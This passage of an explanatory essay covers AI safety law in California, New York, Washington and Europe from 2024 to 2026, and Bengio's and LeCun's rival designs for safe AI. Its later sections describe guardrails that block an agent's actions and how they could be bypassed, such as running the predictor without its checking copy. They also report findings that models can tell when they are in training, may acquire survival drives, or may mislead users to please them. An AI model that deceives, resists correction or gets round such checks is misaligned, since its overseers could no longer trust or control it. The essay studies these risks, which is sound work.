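Newsom's point about the threshold is sound, and it applied to Biden's order too. But covering more models, the natural remedy, would have increased the burden on the smaller developers whom Li and Ng wanted to protect. Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. A test based on high-risk use also suits a system that screens job applicants, but it can miss a model that helps someone design a pathogen through an ordinary chat window.

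The scientists may have influenced this decision. Newsom named none of them in his message, but his preference for regulating uses of AI matches Ng's, and his complaint about the threshold partly matches Li's. He then asked Li to help lead a group of experts who would propose better rules. He also had other reasons to hesitate, since senior Democrats opposed the bill and he was proud of the state's AI industry. Early in his message, he mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

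### What survived in SB 53

Li led the working group with Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of the California Supreme Court. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders assess the risks, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of incidents. The group also held that lawmakers need not wait for a harm to happen before treating it as real, which was close to Bengio's argument.

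Wiener had already introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, and he expanded it after the report. Anthropic endorsed the bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and the law took effect in January 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
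| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Ban on releases with unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

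SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they plan to manage catastrophic risk and to follow those plans. It does not let the state punish a company for releasing a dangerous model if the company described the danger honestly and followed its plan. For the company in the earlier example, which spent $278 million on training, the maximum penalty fell from about $28 million to $1 million. SB 53 also dropped the rules for computing clusters and the supervisory board, but kept the plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would help the academic researchers Li was worried about.

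SB 53 kept the compute threshold that Newsom had criticised in 2024, and it did not extend the law to small, specialised models or limit it to high-risk uses. His stated objections therefore do not fully explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. The more obvious difference is that SB 53 required much less of companies. Still, Li probably had more effect on California's law than any other scientist in the dispute, because she helped defeat the first bill and then helped write the recommendations behind its replacement.

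### New York and the later laws

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its sponsors were Assembly member Alex Bores, a former computer scientist, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Hinton and Bengio supported it. The version the legislature passed kept SB 1047's central idea by prohibiting developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

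Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December after its sponsors agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The final version dropped the ban on risky releases and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's usual 15 days, and created an office in New York's financial regulator to oversee the companies. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315. Federal attempts to pre-empt state laws threatened all of these measures. Wiener and Bores both later ran for Congress.

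In September 2026 California returned to outside checks, which SB 53 had left out, with two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. As first introduced, SB 813 would have authorised private bodies to set AI safety standards and certify developers who met them, and AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Hinton, Bengio and colleagues, again including Russell and Lessig, signed an open letter that called SB 813 the best-designed model yet because it could adapt as the technology changed. Fathom, an organisation that developed the model, says in its press release *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California* that the private bodies would offer companies legal clarity as well as accountability.

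Private certifiers can hire specialists and revise their standards faster than a legislature can amend a law. They may also compete for customers by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Bengio had written in support of SB 1047 that society "cannot let corporations grade their own homework". Whether SB 813's approach prevents companies from effectively grading themselves depends on who pays the certifiers and how readily the state dismisses lenient ones.

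## Washington and other governments put growth first in 2025

While California and New York were writing laws for frontier developers, the federal government was removing requirements. On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, the 59th of 78 presidential actions cancelled in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The preamble criticises diversity programmes, open borders and climate policy, but gives no specific reason for dropping the AI order. Developers no longer had to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations or the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent version of this reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it.

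Three days later Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made "global AI dominance" national policy. The order calls for AI systems free of "engineered social agendas" and does not mention catastrophic risk. It gave three presidential advisers 180 days to produce an action plan.

One of the three was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had held a fundraiser for Trump in 2024. Trump chose him that December as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks was a special government employee, which limited him to 130 days of government work a year but let him keep his role at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. Senator Warren's office calculated in a letter (2025) that his 130th business day had passed on 25 July. The White House said it counted only the days he did government work. He left the post in March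 2026 and became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, according to The Daily Signal.

### The Paris summit

France hosted the third of the summits that began at Bletchley Park, and named it the AI Action Summit. Its organisers hoped to attract investment to Europe's AI industry, according to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). Vance, by then vice president, told the delegates on 11 February that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety.

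Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He repeated his 2024 warning about regulatory capture, saying that when a very large company asks for safety rules, politicians should ask whom the rules would benefit. That question is fair, but it would not have helped anyone judge SB 1047, because the largest companies had opposed the bill. Vance was also addressing a trade dispute when he warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

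Vance ended his speech with a story about holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but serve liberty and prosperity in the right ones, and suggested that people could think of AI the same way. He thus accepted a version of Bengio's comparison of AI with weapons, which LeCun had rejected in 2023, and concluded that America should build faster. He added that this did not mean that all concerns about safety "go out the window".

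The summit's closing declaration called for AI that was "safe, secure and trustworthy", among other things. Its 61 signatories included China, France, Germany and India, according to Dawn's *UK, US refuse to sign AI declaration* (2025). The United States and Britain did not sign, but their public positions differed. Vance had complained about too much regulation, while the British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did not address "harder questions" about national security. Twycross (2025), a British minister, repeated the British explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords five months later.

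Reporters suspected that Britain wanted to please Trump. Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration* reported that the prime minister's spokesperson, when asked whether Britain was following the American lead, said they did not know the American reasons. No public document shows whether the reporters were right. Britain's criticism of the declaration had some merit, since it contained less about extreme risks than the Bletchley declaration. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity for that reason.

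### The renamed institutes

Three days after the summit, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the institute's work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, according to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

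UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reported opposing views of the change. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said it had focused on security from the start. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, thought the government was turning away from safety. Both had a point, because the institute kept its work on extreme risks but said it would not work on bias or free speech. The change was therefore a bigger loss for critics who put present harms first than for Bengio.

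Kyle's statement to Parliament also contains the clearest official reference to a scientist among the decisions of that year. He cited the international report that Bengio led as a warning that risks might come "from the models themselves", not only from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The government was using Bengio's report to justify an institute that had just removed "safety" from its name. Labour had pledged in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the developers of the most powerful models, but introduced no bill to do so in 2025.

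The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But he kept the centre and told it to test models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) came out on 23 July. According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, Dean Ball, then an adviser in the White House science office, was the main drafter of the plan, which recommends more than 90 actions. The plan compares AI to the space race. It recommends that agencies remove rules that hinder AI and delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk.

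The plan supports open-weight models for much the same reasons as LeCun. It adds that it matters for America to make the leading ones because they could become world standards. It leaves the decision to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer", whereas Bengio wants elected governments to make that decision for potentially dangerous models.

Much of the safety agenda survived in other parts of the plan. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), states that the inner workings of frontier models are "poorly understood" and that this makes their behaviour hard to predict. Bengio had said the same when he objected to LeCun's comparison with jet engines. The plan recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a research programme on how to interpret and control AI systems, on the grounds that the armed forces cannot rely on unpredictable systems.

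CAISI was to test frontier models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The plan also recommends that institutions with federal research money use only suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen orders and verify customers. It recommends creating a way to enforce this instead of relying on suppliers' promises. Other recommendations cover responses to AI incidents and ways to check the location of advanced chips to keep them out of hostile countries.

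Some safety advocates were pleased. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, put the section on testing frontier models first among the parts that the Institute for Law & AI welcomed, though he said the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* called the inclusion of such tests critical. But CAISI would test models "in partnership with" their developers, and the plan did not restore the duty to report that Trump had abolished in January, so the government now depended on the companies' cooperation to learn what their models could do.

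### The attempt to stop state laws

Republicans in Congress had tried to stop states from regulating AI themselves. The budget bill that the House passed on 22 May, by 215 votes to 214, would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI. States could still have enforced general laws, such as those on fraud. The ban would have blocked SB 53 and the RAISE Act, neither of which was yet in force.

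The Senate was using a procedure that lets it pass budget measures by a simple majority but requires every provision to affect federal spending or revenue. So Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort there, made the ban a condition for receiving federal broadband money. In the final version, that money was a new $500 million fund, and a state could keep its AI laws if it gave up its share.

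OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz supported a single national standard, because companies would otherwise have to follow as many as fifty sets of rules. This is a reasonable argument for a federal law, but Congress had not passed one, so the states would have had to stop regulating with nothing to replace their rules. Amodei made this objection in the New York Times and proposed a federal transparency requirement instead.

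Opposition to the ban was broad. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to oppose it, as did 17 Republican governors. Country musicians wanted to protect a Tennessee law against AI imitations of their voices, and parents' groups wanted to keep laws on children's safety. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, campaigned against the ban, calling it a gift to large technology companies. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said she had voted for the House bill without knowing it contained the ban. Safety groups lobbied too, but most of the coalition had concerns other than catastrophic risk.

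Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, first agreed with Cruz to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws on children and artists. She withdrew a day later because she thought the exemptions too weak, and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to delete the whole provision. The Senate deleted it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to delete the ban once he had lost, but it does show that hardly any senator wanted to go on record defending it.

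Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed. Trump then signed the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on 11 December. A president cannot override a state law simply by signing an order, so he instructed officials to put pressure on the states in several other ways:

- The Justice Department had 30 days to set up a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court, for example on the grounds that they regulate commerce between states.
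- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to some of the remaining federal broadband money, as far as federal law allowed.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when a state law that changes a model's "truthful outputs" amounts to forcing the company to deceive people.
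- Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, were to draft a federal law for Congress.

The lawsuits looked hard to win, because in 2023 the Supreme Court had upheld a California law on how farmers keep pigs, even though nearly all the farmers it affected lived in other states. The threat to funding was more immediate for poor and rural states than for California.

The order singles out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination and does not name SB 53. Its exemptions include child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI, but not catastrophic risk, and they apply only to the draft federal law, not to the lawsuits. The order also told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that might violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to disclose information. A hostile lawyer could argue that SB 53 does this by making companies publish safety plans. The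 Action Plan had promised in July not to interfere with "prudent" state laws, but by December Trump wanted one "minimally burdensome" national standard. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act later that month.

### Europe and Canada

Europe also moved towards lighter rules, though it started from a much stricter position. In February 2025, during the week of the Paris summit, the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI and dropped a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's main duties. The Commission refused at first. In November it proposed a delay as part of its Digital Omnibus package, saying that the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready.

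The change became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties on high-risk systems, such as hiring software, were due to apply. Developers of these systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and makers of products with built-in AI, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The same law bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

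The delay did not cover developers of general-purpose models, whose duties had begun in August 2025. The code of practice that Bengio helped write therefore stayed in use. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, while Meta refused and said it went beyond the Act. As in Britain, rules on discrimination and other everyday harms were set back more than those on extreme risks.

Bengio had less success at home. He had urged Canada's parliament to pass a bill on high-impact AI systems, but it died in January 2025 when the government suspended the session. Evan Solomon, who became the country's first AI minister that May, said he would put economic benefits ahead of regulation.

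### The call to prohibit superintelligence

The safety side gave its main public answer on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such systems safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

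The statement was narrower than the 2023 pause letter, because companies could go on improving AI for medicine or programming. It was also much stronger, since it had no time limit and put the burden of proof on developers. Both conditions are hard to apply. Nobody specified how many scientists make a consensus. LeCun already believes that engineers will be able to control superhuman machines and Bengio does not, so their disagreement alone could keep the prohibition in place for a long time. A government would also have to stop developers before they reached superintelligence, and the statement did not suggest at what point. Ball, who had left the White House by then, called the statement too vague to turn into policy.

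Its supporters could reply that a short public statement has to set a goal before lawyers write the rules. They chose the short format partly to show how many kinds of people agreed. More than 800 people had signed by the first day, and over 100,000 signed later. The signers included Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Yao. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed, and so did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, from the other side of American politics. Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed.

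The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, and neither did LeCun. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed the 2023 sentence on extinction, which required nothing of them, but this statement called for a ban on what some of their companies openly planned to build. The Future of Life Institute also published a survey of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe. The institute had an interest in that result, and most people had probably not thought much about the question before. No government adopted the ban, and seven weeks after the statement Trump signed his order against state AI laws.

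### Why policy changed

Investors had access to the administration. Sacks stayed at Craft Ventures while in office, and he signed the Action Plan. Trump launched the plan at an event co-hosted by the All-In podcast, which Sacks helps present. The December order required officials to consult Sacks on which state laws to sue over and which to put on the list. In 2026 Trump named Andreessen, Zuckerberg and Huang to his council of science advisers.

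The investors had access to Trump but may not have changed his mind, since he had promised to repeal Biden's order before most of them supported him. Their influence was also limited in Congress, where almost every senator voted against them on state laws despite the White House's sympathy for their position. Their influence is clearest in December, when Trump used an executive order to pursue a policy that Congress had just refused, and an investor helped direct the work.

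Officials cited competition with China in nearly all their explanations. The Action Plan says the United States is in a race for "global dominance", and the December order refers to a "race with adversaries". Vance explained the reasoning most plainly in a May 2025 interview with the New York Times, when he said that if America paused, China might not. Hinton had raised the same problem in 2023.

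The Chinese company DeepSeek cannot explain the repeal of Biden's order, although many people date this concern to its R1 model. DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable open-weight model, on 20 January 2025, the same day Trump revoked the order. Trump signed the replacement on 23 January, before the panic on the American stock market on 27 January. DeepSeek more plausibly strengthened the case for American open models in the Action Plan and for investment in Europe.

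Trump's decision on chip sales also fits poorly with the idea that beating China was his top priority. On 8 December, three days before he cited the race with China in his order, he said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips there, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. Sacks and Huang argued that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. They may be right, but slowing down an American company would hardly help China more than selling it advanced chips.

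The belief that the warnings had failed is the least documented of the three causes. This argument appears in neither the January orders nor the December one. Sacks wrote on X in August 2025 that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. He said they had predicted that one leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind, but the best models were all performing at about the same level. He wrote this after the Action Plan came out, so it doesn't show that the belief shaped the plan.

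His evidence counts against a sudden takeoff by a single company. But it does not bear on misuse, which had been central to Bengio's warnings and which several capable competitors could make more likely. A quiet 2025 was also consistent with the forecast Bengio made in 2023.

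## Bengio's and LeCun's rival designs for safe AI, 2025 and 2026

While governments were loosening their AI rules in 2025, Bengio and LeCun each founded an organisation to build an alternative to today's LLMs. Both think the usual training does not produce systems people can reliably control. Bengio wants a system with no goals of its own, and LeCun wants one that can only pursue the goals people give it.

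### LawZero and the Scientist AI

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI, as Booth reported in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy* (2025). Mila, his Montreal institute, incubated the non-profit, which had about 30 employees in 2026, according to Wikipedia's *LawZero*. The Future of Life Institute, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences gave it nearly $30 million, according to Particle.news' *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to build non-agentic ‘Scientist AI’ as a guardrail*. LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation in August 2025. The September 2026 award from Canada and Germany was several times larger than the first donations.

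In February 2025, Bengio and twelve co-authors published the design for Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the means to act on the world, and they think removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but it is supposed to have no goals and can act only by answering questions.

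The system has two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the available data and gives each one a probability. An inference machine then uses those theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. For example, it might estimate a 70% chance that a new drug will lower blood pressure, after weighing the theories that predict success against those that predict failure. The system keeps no memory between questions, which should make it harder for a hidden plan to continue from one answer to the next.

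Bengio thinks that LLMs, which learn by imitating human text, may pick up people's knowledge and also their drives, including the wish to survive. Scientist AI would learn from the same text in a different form. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The training data would record only that the company made this statement on a particular date. The system would judge separately, from all the evidence, whether the product is safe.

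The second safeguard, which LawZero calls consequence invariance, is that developers may not train the system with rewards for anything that happens after people use its answers. Otherwise a system that forecasts elections might learn to sway voters, because a forecast can come true by changing votes. Scientist AI would instead learn from a fixed set of data, so influencing the world would not improve its score.

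Bengio and his co-authors also expect their method to make hidden agendas less likely, because it gives shorter theories a higher starting probability. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves that probability, so a theory that needs ten extra bits to describe a secret goal starts out 1,024 times less likely than the same theory without it. This helps only if the secret goal does not also make the theory fit the data better, and much of the data describes people who have secret goals.

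### How it would block an action

Bengio expects companies to build agents whether or not he approves, so he also wants to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks each action an agent proposes. It would consider the plausible meanings of a safety rule, estimate the chance that the action breaks the rule, and reject the action if that chance is above a set threshold.

Lu and Bengio use the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose the threshold is a 5% chance of serious harm, and the guardrail considers three theories about the patch, with invented numbers:

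| Theory | Chance that it is right | Chance of harm if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| The patch simply repairs the flaw | 70% | 0.1% |
| It also interrupts a service | 25% | 1% |
| It opens a new security hole | 5% | 40% |

The average risk is

0.70 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.0232,

or about 2.3%, so a guardrail that uses the average lets the agent go ahead.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a more cautious rule. For each theory, the guardrail multiplies the chance that the theory is right by the chance of harm if it is, then acts as if the theory with the largest product were true. Here the products are 0.0007, 0.0025 and 0.02, so the guardrail picks the security-hole theory, estimates the risk at 40% and blocks the patch. Bengio and colleagues prove that this rule will not underestimate the true risk once the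 system has seen enough data, provided that the true theory is among those it considers and the data are independent samples from one unchanging source. They admit that the condition on the data is unrealistic and offer a weaker guarantee for data that change over time.

The threshold also has to be much lower than it might seem. If an agent takes 25 actions and each has a 10% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful result is

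1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93.

Keeping the total risk below 1% over 25 actions requires a threshold of about 0.04% per action. An agent that takes a million actions would need a threshold of about one in a hundred million, and nobody has shown that a neural network can estimate such small probabilities accurately.

Bengio's team tested several guardrails in a simple game. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options to earn rewards, but a reward above a set limit caused an explosion and ended the game. The most cautious guardrails blocked almost every choice, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned very little. Looser guardrails led to more explosions and, up to a point, higher earnings. Even a guardrail that knew the true risks often failed to prevent an explosion when it allowed choices with up to a 10% risk, because the small risks added up.

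The 2026 version of the design compares the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it. If *p* is the chance of harm with the answer and *q* the chance without it, the guardrail withholds the answer when

ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] − ln[*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)] > α,

where α is the threshold. With *p* at 3% and *q* at 1%, the difference is about 1.12. A threshold of 0.69, which allows the odds of harm to double, would therefore block the answer. This version makes more sense when refusing is also risky, as with a patch for a flaw that attackers are already using.

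### The safety case of 2026

LawZero's main result so far is a mathematical argument. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm even with the guardrail in place. They prove, under stated conditions, that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

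All the predictors that training might start from can be grouped by how badly they fit the data. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training could raise that share by accident. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

Those numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Bengio and his co-authors argue that *R* is tiny because a predictor could cause a catastrophe only by consistently understating the danger over many questions. They say *C* is small because training never rewards a predictor for causing harm. The second claim is less secure, because training tends to produce some networks rather than others that fit the data equally well, and it might tend to produce dangerous ones for reasons nobody has noticed.

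The argument also does not cover misuse, honest mistakes, dangers that the data do not reveal, or agents built on top of the predictor. It specifies what the system for labelling statements must achieve but provides no finished algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the work a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and proposes experiments to test it.

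In one of LawZero's published experiments on existing language models, researchers disturbed the models' internal activity during a particular sentence, then asked them which sentence it was. The models could identify it, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers suggest that a model might use such signals to detect that it is in training, which would make its behaviour during training a poorer guide to its later behaviour. This supports Bengio's worry about LLMs but doesn't test his alternative.

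From the start, LawZero planned a quicker project alongside its new kind of AI. The February 2025 proposal included a short-term plan to fine-tune an existing LLM as a guardrail, and a long-term plan to train Scientist AI from scratch without imitating people. By 2026 LawZero was strongly promoting the guardrail. Iulian Serban, its head of research and development, said in July that Scientist AI was ideal for monitoring other companies' most advanced systems. In September, after the summer's agent incidents, Lu and Bengio presented it as one of several layers of protection, along with limits on permissions, independent checks and human approval.

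This aim is more modest than replacing agents, but still difficult. Bengio and his co-authors wrote in 2025 that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. LawZero would therefore have to keep up with companies that spend far more than it does, or persuade them to build the guardrail themselves.

### LeCun leaves Meta

LeCun had run Meta's AI research group for more than a decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026). In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg reorganised the company's AI work under Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI, and focused it on LLMs. In November LeCun announced that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company that would build systems with the abilities he thinks LLMs lack. He said Meta would be a partner.

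LeCun was less diplomatic in a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times. He called Wang inexperienced in research and said that nobody tells a researcher like himself what to do. He thought some people at Meta would have preferred him to stop calling LLMs a dead end on the way to superintelligence. This is LeCun's own account, but it is consistent with what he had been saying about LLMs for years.

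LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). That is more than 30 times LawZero's early donations. The investors, who included Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office, valued the company at $3.5 billion before the new money. Patience (2026), in *Yann LeCun’s AMI Raises $1BN Seed Round*, calls this the largest seed round in European history and expects the Paris company to sell to industry, robotics and health care, where the weaknesses of LLMs matter most.

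### Objective-driven AI

LeCun calls his design objective-driven AI and set out its main parts in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The system uses its sensors to estimate the current state of the world. It then considers many possible sequences of actions and uses a world model to predict the outcome of each. A cost function scores every predicted outcome, giving lower scores to those closer to the goal. Additional cost functions, called guardrails, raise the scores of plans that would do harm. The system carries out the first step of the plan with the lowest total score, observes what happens and plans again.

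Consider a hospital robot that has to deliver medicine by one of three routes. Its basic cost is the time in seconds, and the guardrail adds the chance of hitting somebody multiplied by a weight *w*:

total cost = time + *w* × chance of a collision.

| Route | Time | Chance of a collision | Total cost if *w* = 500 | Total cost if *w* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded corridor | 20 | 2% | 30 | 220 |
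| Side passage | 35 | 0.1% | 35.5 | 45 |
| Outside path | 60 | 0% | 60 | 60 |

The robot goes through the crowd with the low weight and takes the side passage with the high weight. Engineers could also set a firm limit, such as excluding every plan with a collision risk above 0.05%. That would leave only the outside path, however urgent the delivery. LeCun often describes guardrails in this stricter way, as conditions the system must satisfy.

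Unlike an LLM, LeCun's system would compare predicted results before it acted, and engineers could change its goal or guardrails without retraining it. He thinks this would make it more useful and easier to control.

All of this depends on a good world model, which LeCun wants to build with a method called JEPA, short for joint embedding predictive architecture. When it learns from video, JEPA turns one part of the video into a compact summary, called an embedding, and does the same with the part that follows. It learns to predict the second summary from the first, so it can leave out unpredictable details. A program that tried to predict every pixel would have to predict how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind, which is impossible, and unnecessary if the goal is only to predict where a car is going. Adding a proposed action as another input makes JEPA a world model for planning.

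If the program gives every scene the same summary, its predictions are always right but useless. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPA aims to prevent it.

LeCun had some evidence that the approach works before he left Meta. In June 2025 the company released V-JEPA 2, which it had trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could plan a robot arm's movements in laboratories it had not been trained in, and Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% when the arm picked up and placed unfamiliar objects. This is impressive for so little robot data, but it is a long way from human-level AI. The experiments also did not test whether guardrails would hold in a system clever enough to look for ways around them.

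### The exchange after Delhi

Bengio presented his idea at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, and LeCun answered with a public post, which the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* reproduces. According to LeCun, Bengio said that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, because goals could give them dangerous drives, and that developers should model them on an idealised scientist.

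LeCun rejected the premise, writing, "I don't think any system can do anything useful without an objective." He agreed with Bengio that LLMs are intrinsically unsafe, but said this was because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. He recommended building systems that must fulfil the goals people give them and respect guardrails, which he called "the exact opposite" of Bengio's approach.

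Bengio and LeCun were partly using the word "objective" for different things. Scientist AI's training objective is to explain the data well, but it is supposed to have no preference about what happens in the world. Bengio agrees with LeCun's claim if an objective means a training objective, but the claim is too strong if it means a preference about the world, because a computer can make a useful weather forecast without preferring sunshine.

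LeCun has a better case when a system has to act, because someone or something must decide what to do with a forecast. Bengio's own design provides for this with a separate program, called a scaffold, that receives a goal and proposes actions. The predictor estimates their effects, and the guardrail excludes those that are too risky. This is close to LeCun's planner, which has a world model, cost functions and guardrails.

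Bengio still differs from LeCun in wanting to keep the goal outside the powerful learned system, in code that people can inspect. LeCun wants the goal built into the system so that it cannot act without it. Bengio's predictor would treat the meaning of a safety rule as uncertain, while LeCun expects engineers to define the guardrails. LeCun's world model would learn largely from video, and Bengio's would reason about statements in language. LeCun intends to build agents from the start, whereas Bengio would first use his system to advise scientists and check other companies' agents.

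Both men blame imitation for the faults of LLMs, but Bengio also blames the later stage of training in which companies reward a model for answers that people approve of. He thinks this can give the model goals that nobody chose, such as pleasing users even by misleading them. LeCun's statement that LLMs have no objectives fits the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. It fits the agents of 2026 less well, because their developers had also rewarded them for completing tasks.

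### Where each design could fail

Somebody could easily turn Scientist AI into an agent. A user could ask it what an agent would do next to reach a goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. The user would supply the goal and the memory that the system lacks. Bengio and his co-authors described this problem in 2025 and proposed that a second copy of the system should block dangerous questions and answers. That might stop an ordinary customer, but not someone who stole the model or a government that owned it, because either could run the model without the second copy.

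Companies also have a commercial reason to turn the predictor into an agent, since customers pay for agents that finish a job. LawZero said in July 2026 that its research already included extending its system to agents. The safety case covers only the predictor, so it would not apply to the agent version, which companies would most want to use.

LeCun's design is vulnerable to misspecification, meaning that a guardrail may not match what people want. Russell and Bengio had already raised this problem with him. The hospital robot is a mild example. An engineer who chose a weight of 500 would have written a guardrail against collisions, but the robot would still have gone through the crowd.

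Choosing a firm limit instead of a weight does not solve this, because the robot still has to recognise harm. Suppose 10,000 of the plans it compares are dangerous, and its harm detector catches 99.9% of them. About ten dangerous plans will still look safe. If these are also the fastest plans, the robot will carry out one of them, because it searches for the fastest plan that looks safe.

LeCun expects engineers to correct such mistakes as they appear. His design makes corrections easier because its goals and guardrails are explicit, while an LLM's tendencies are spread over billions of numbers. This is an advantage as long as the mistakes are small.

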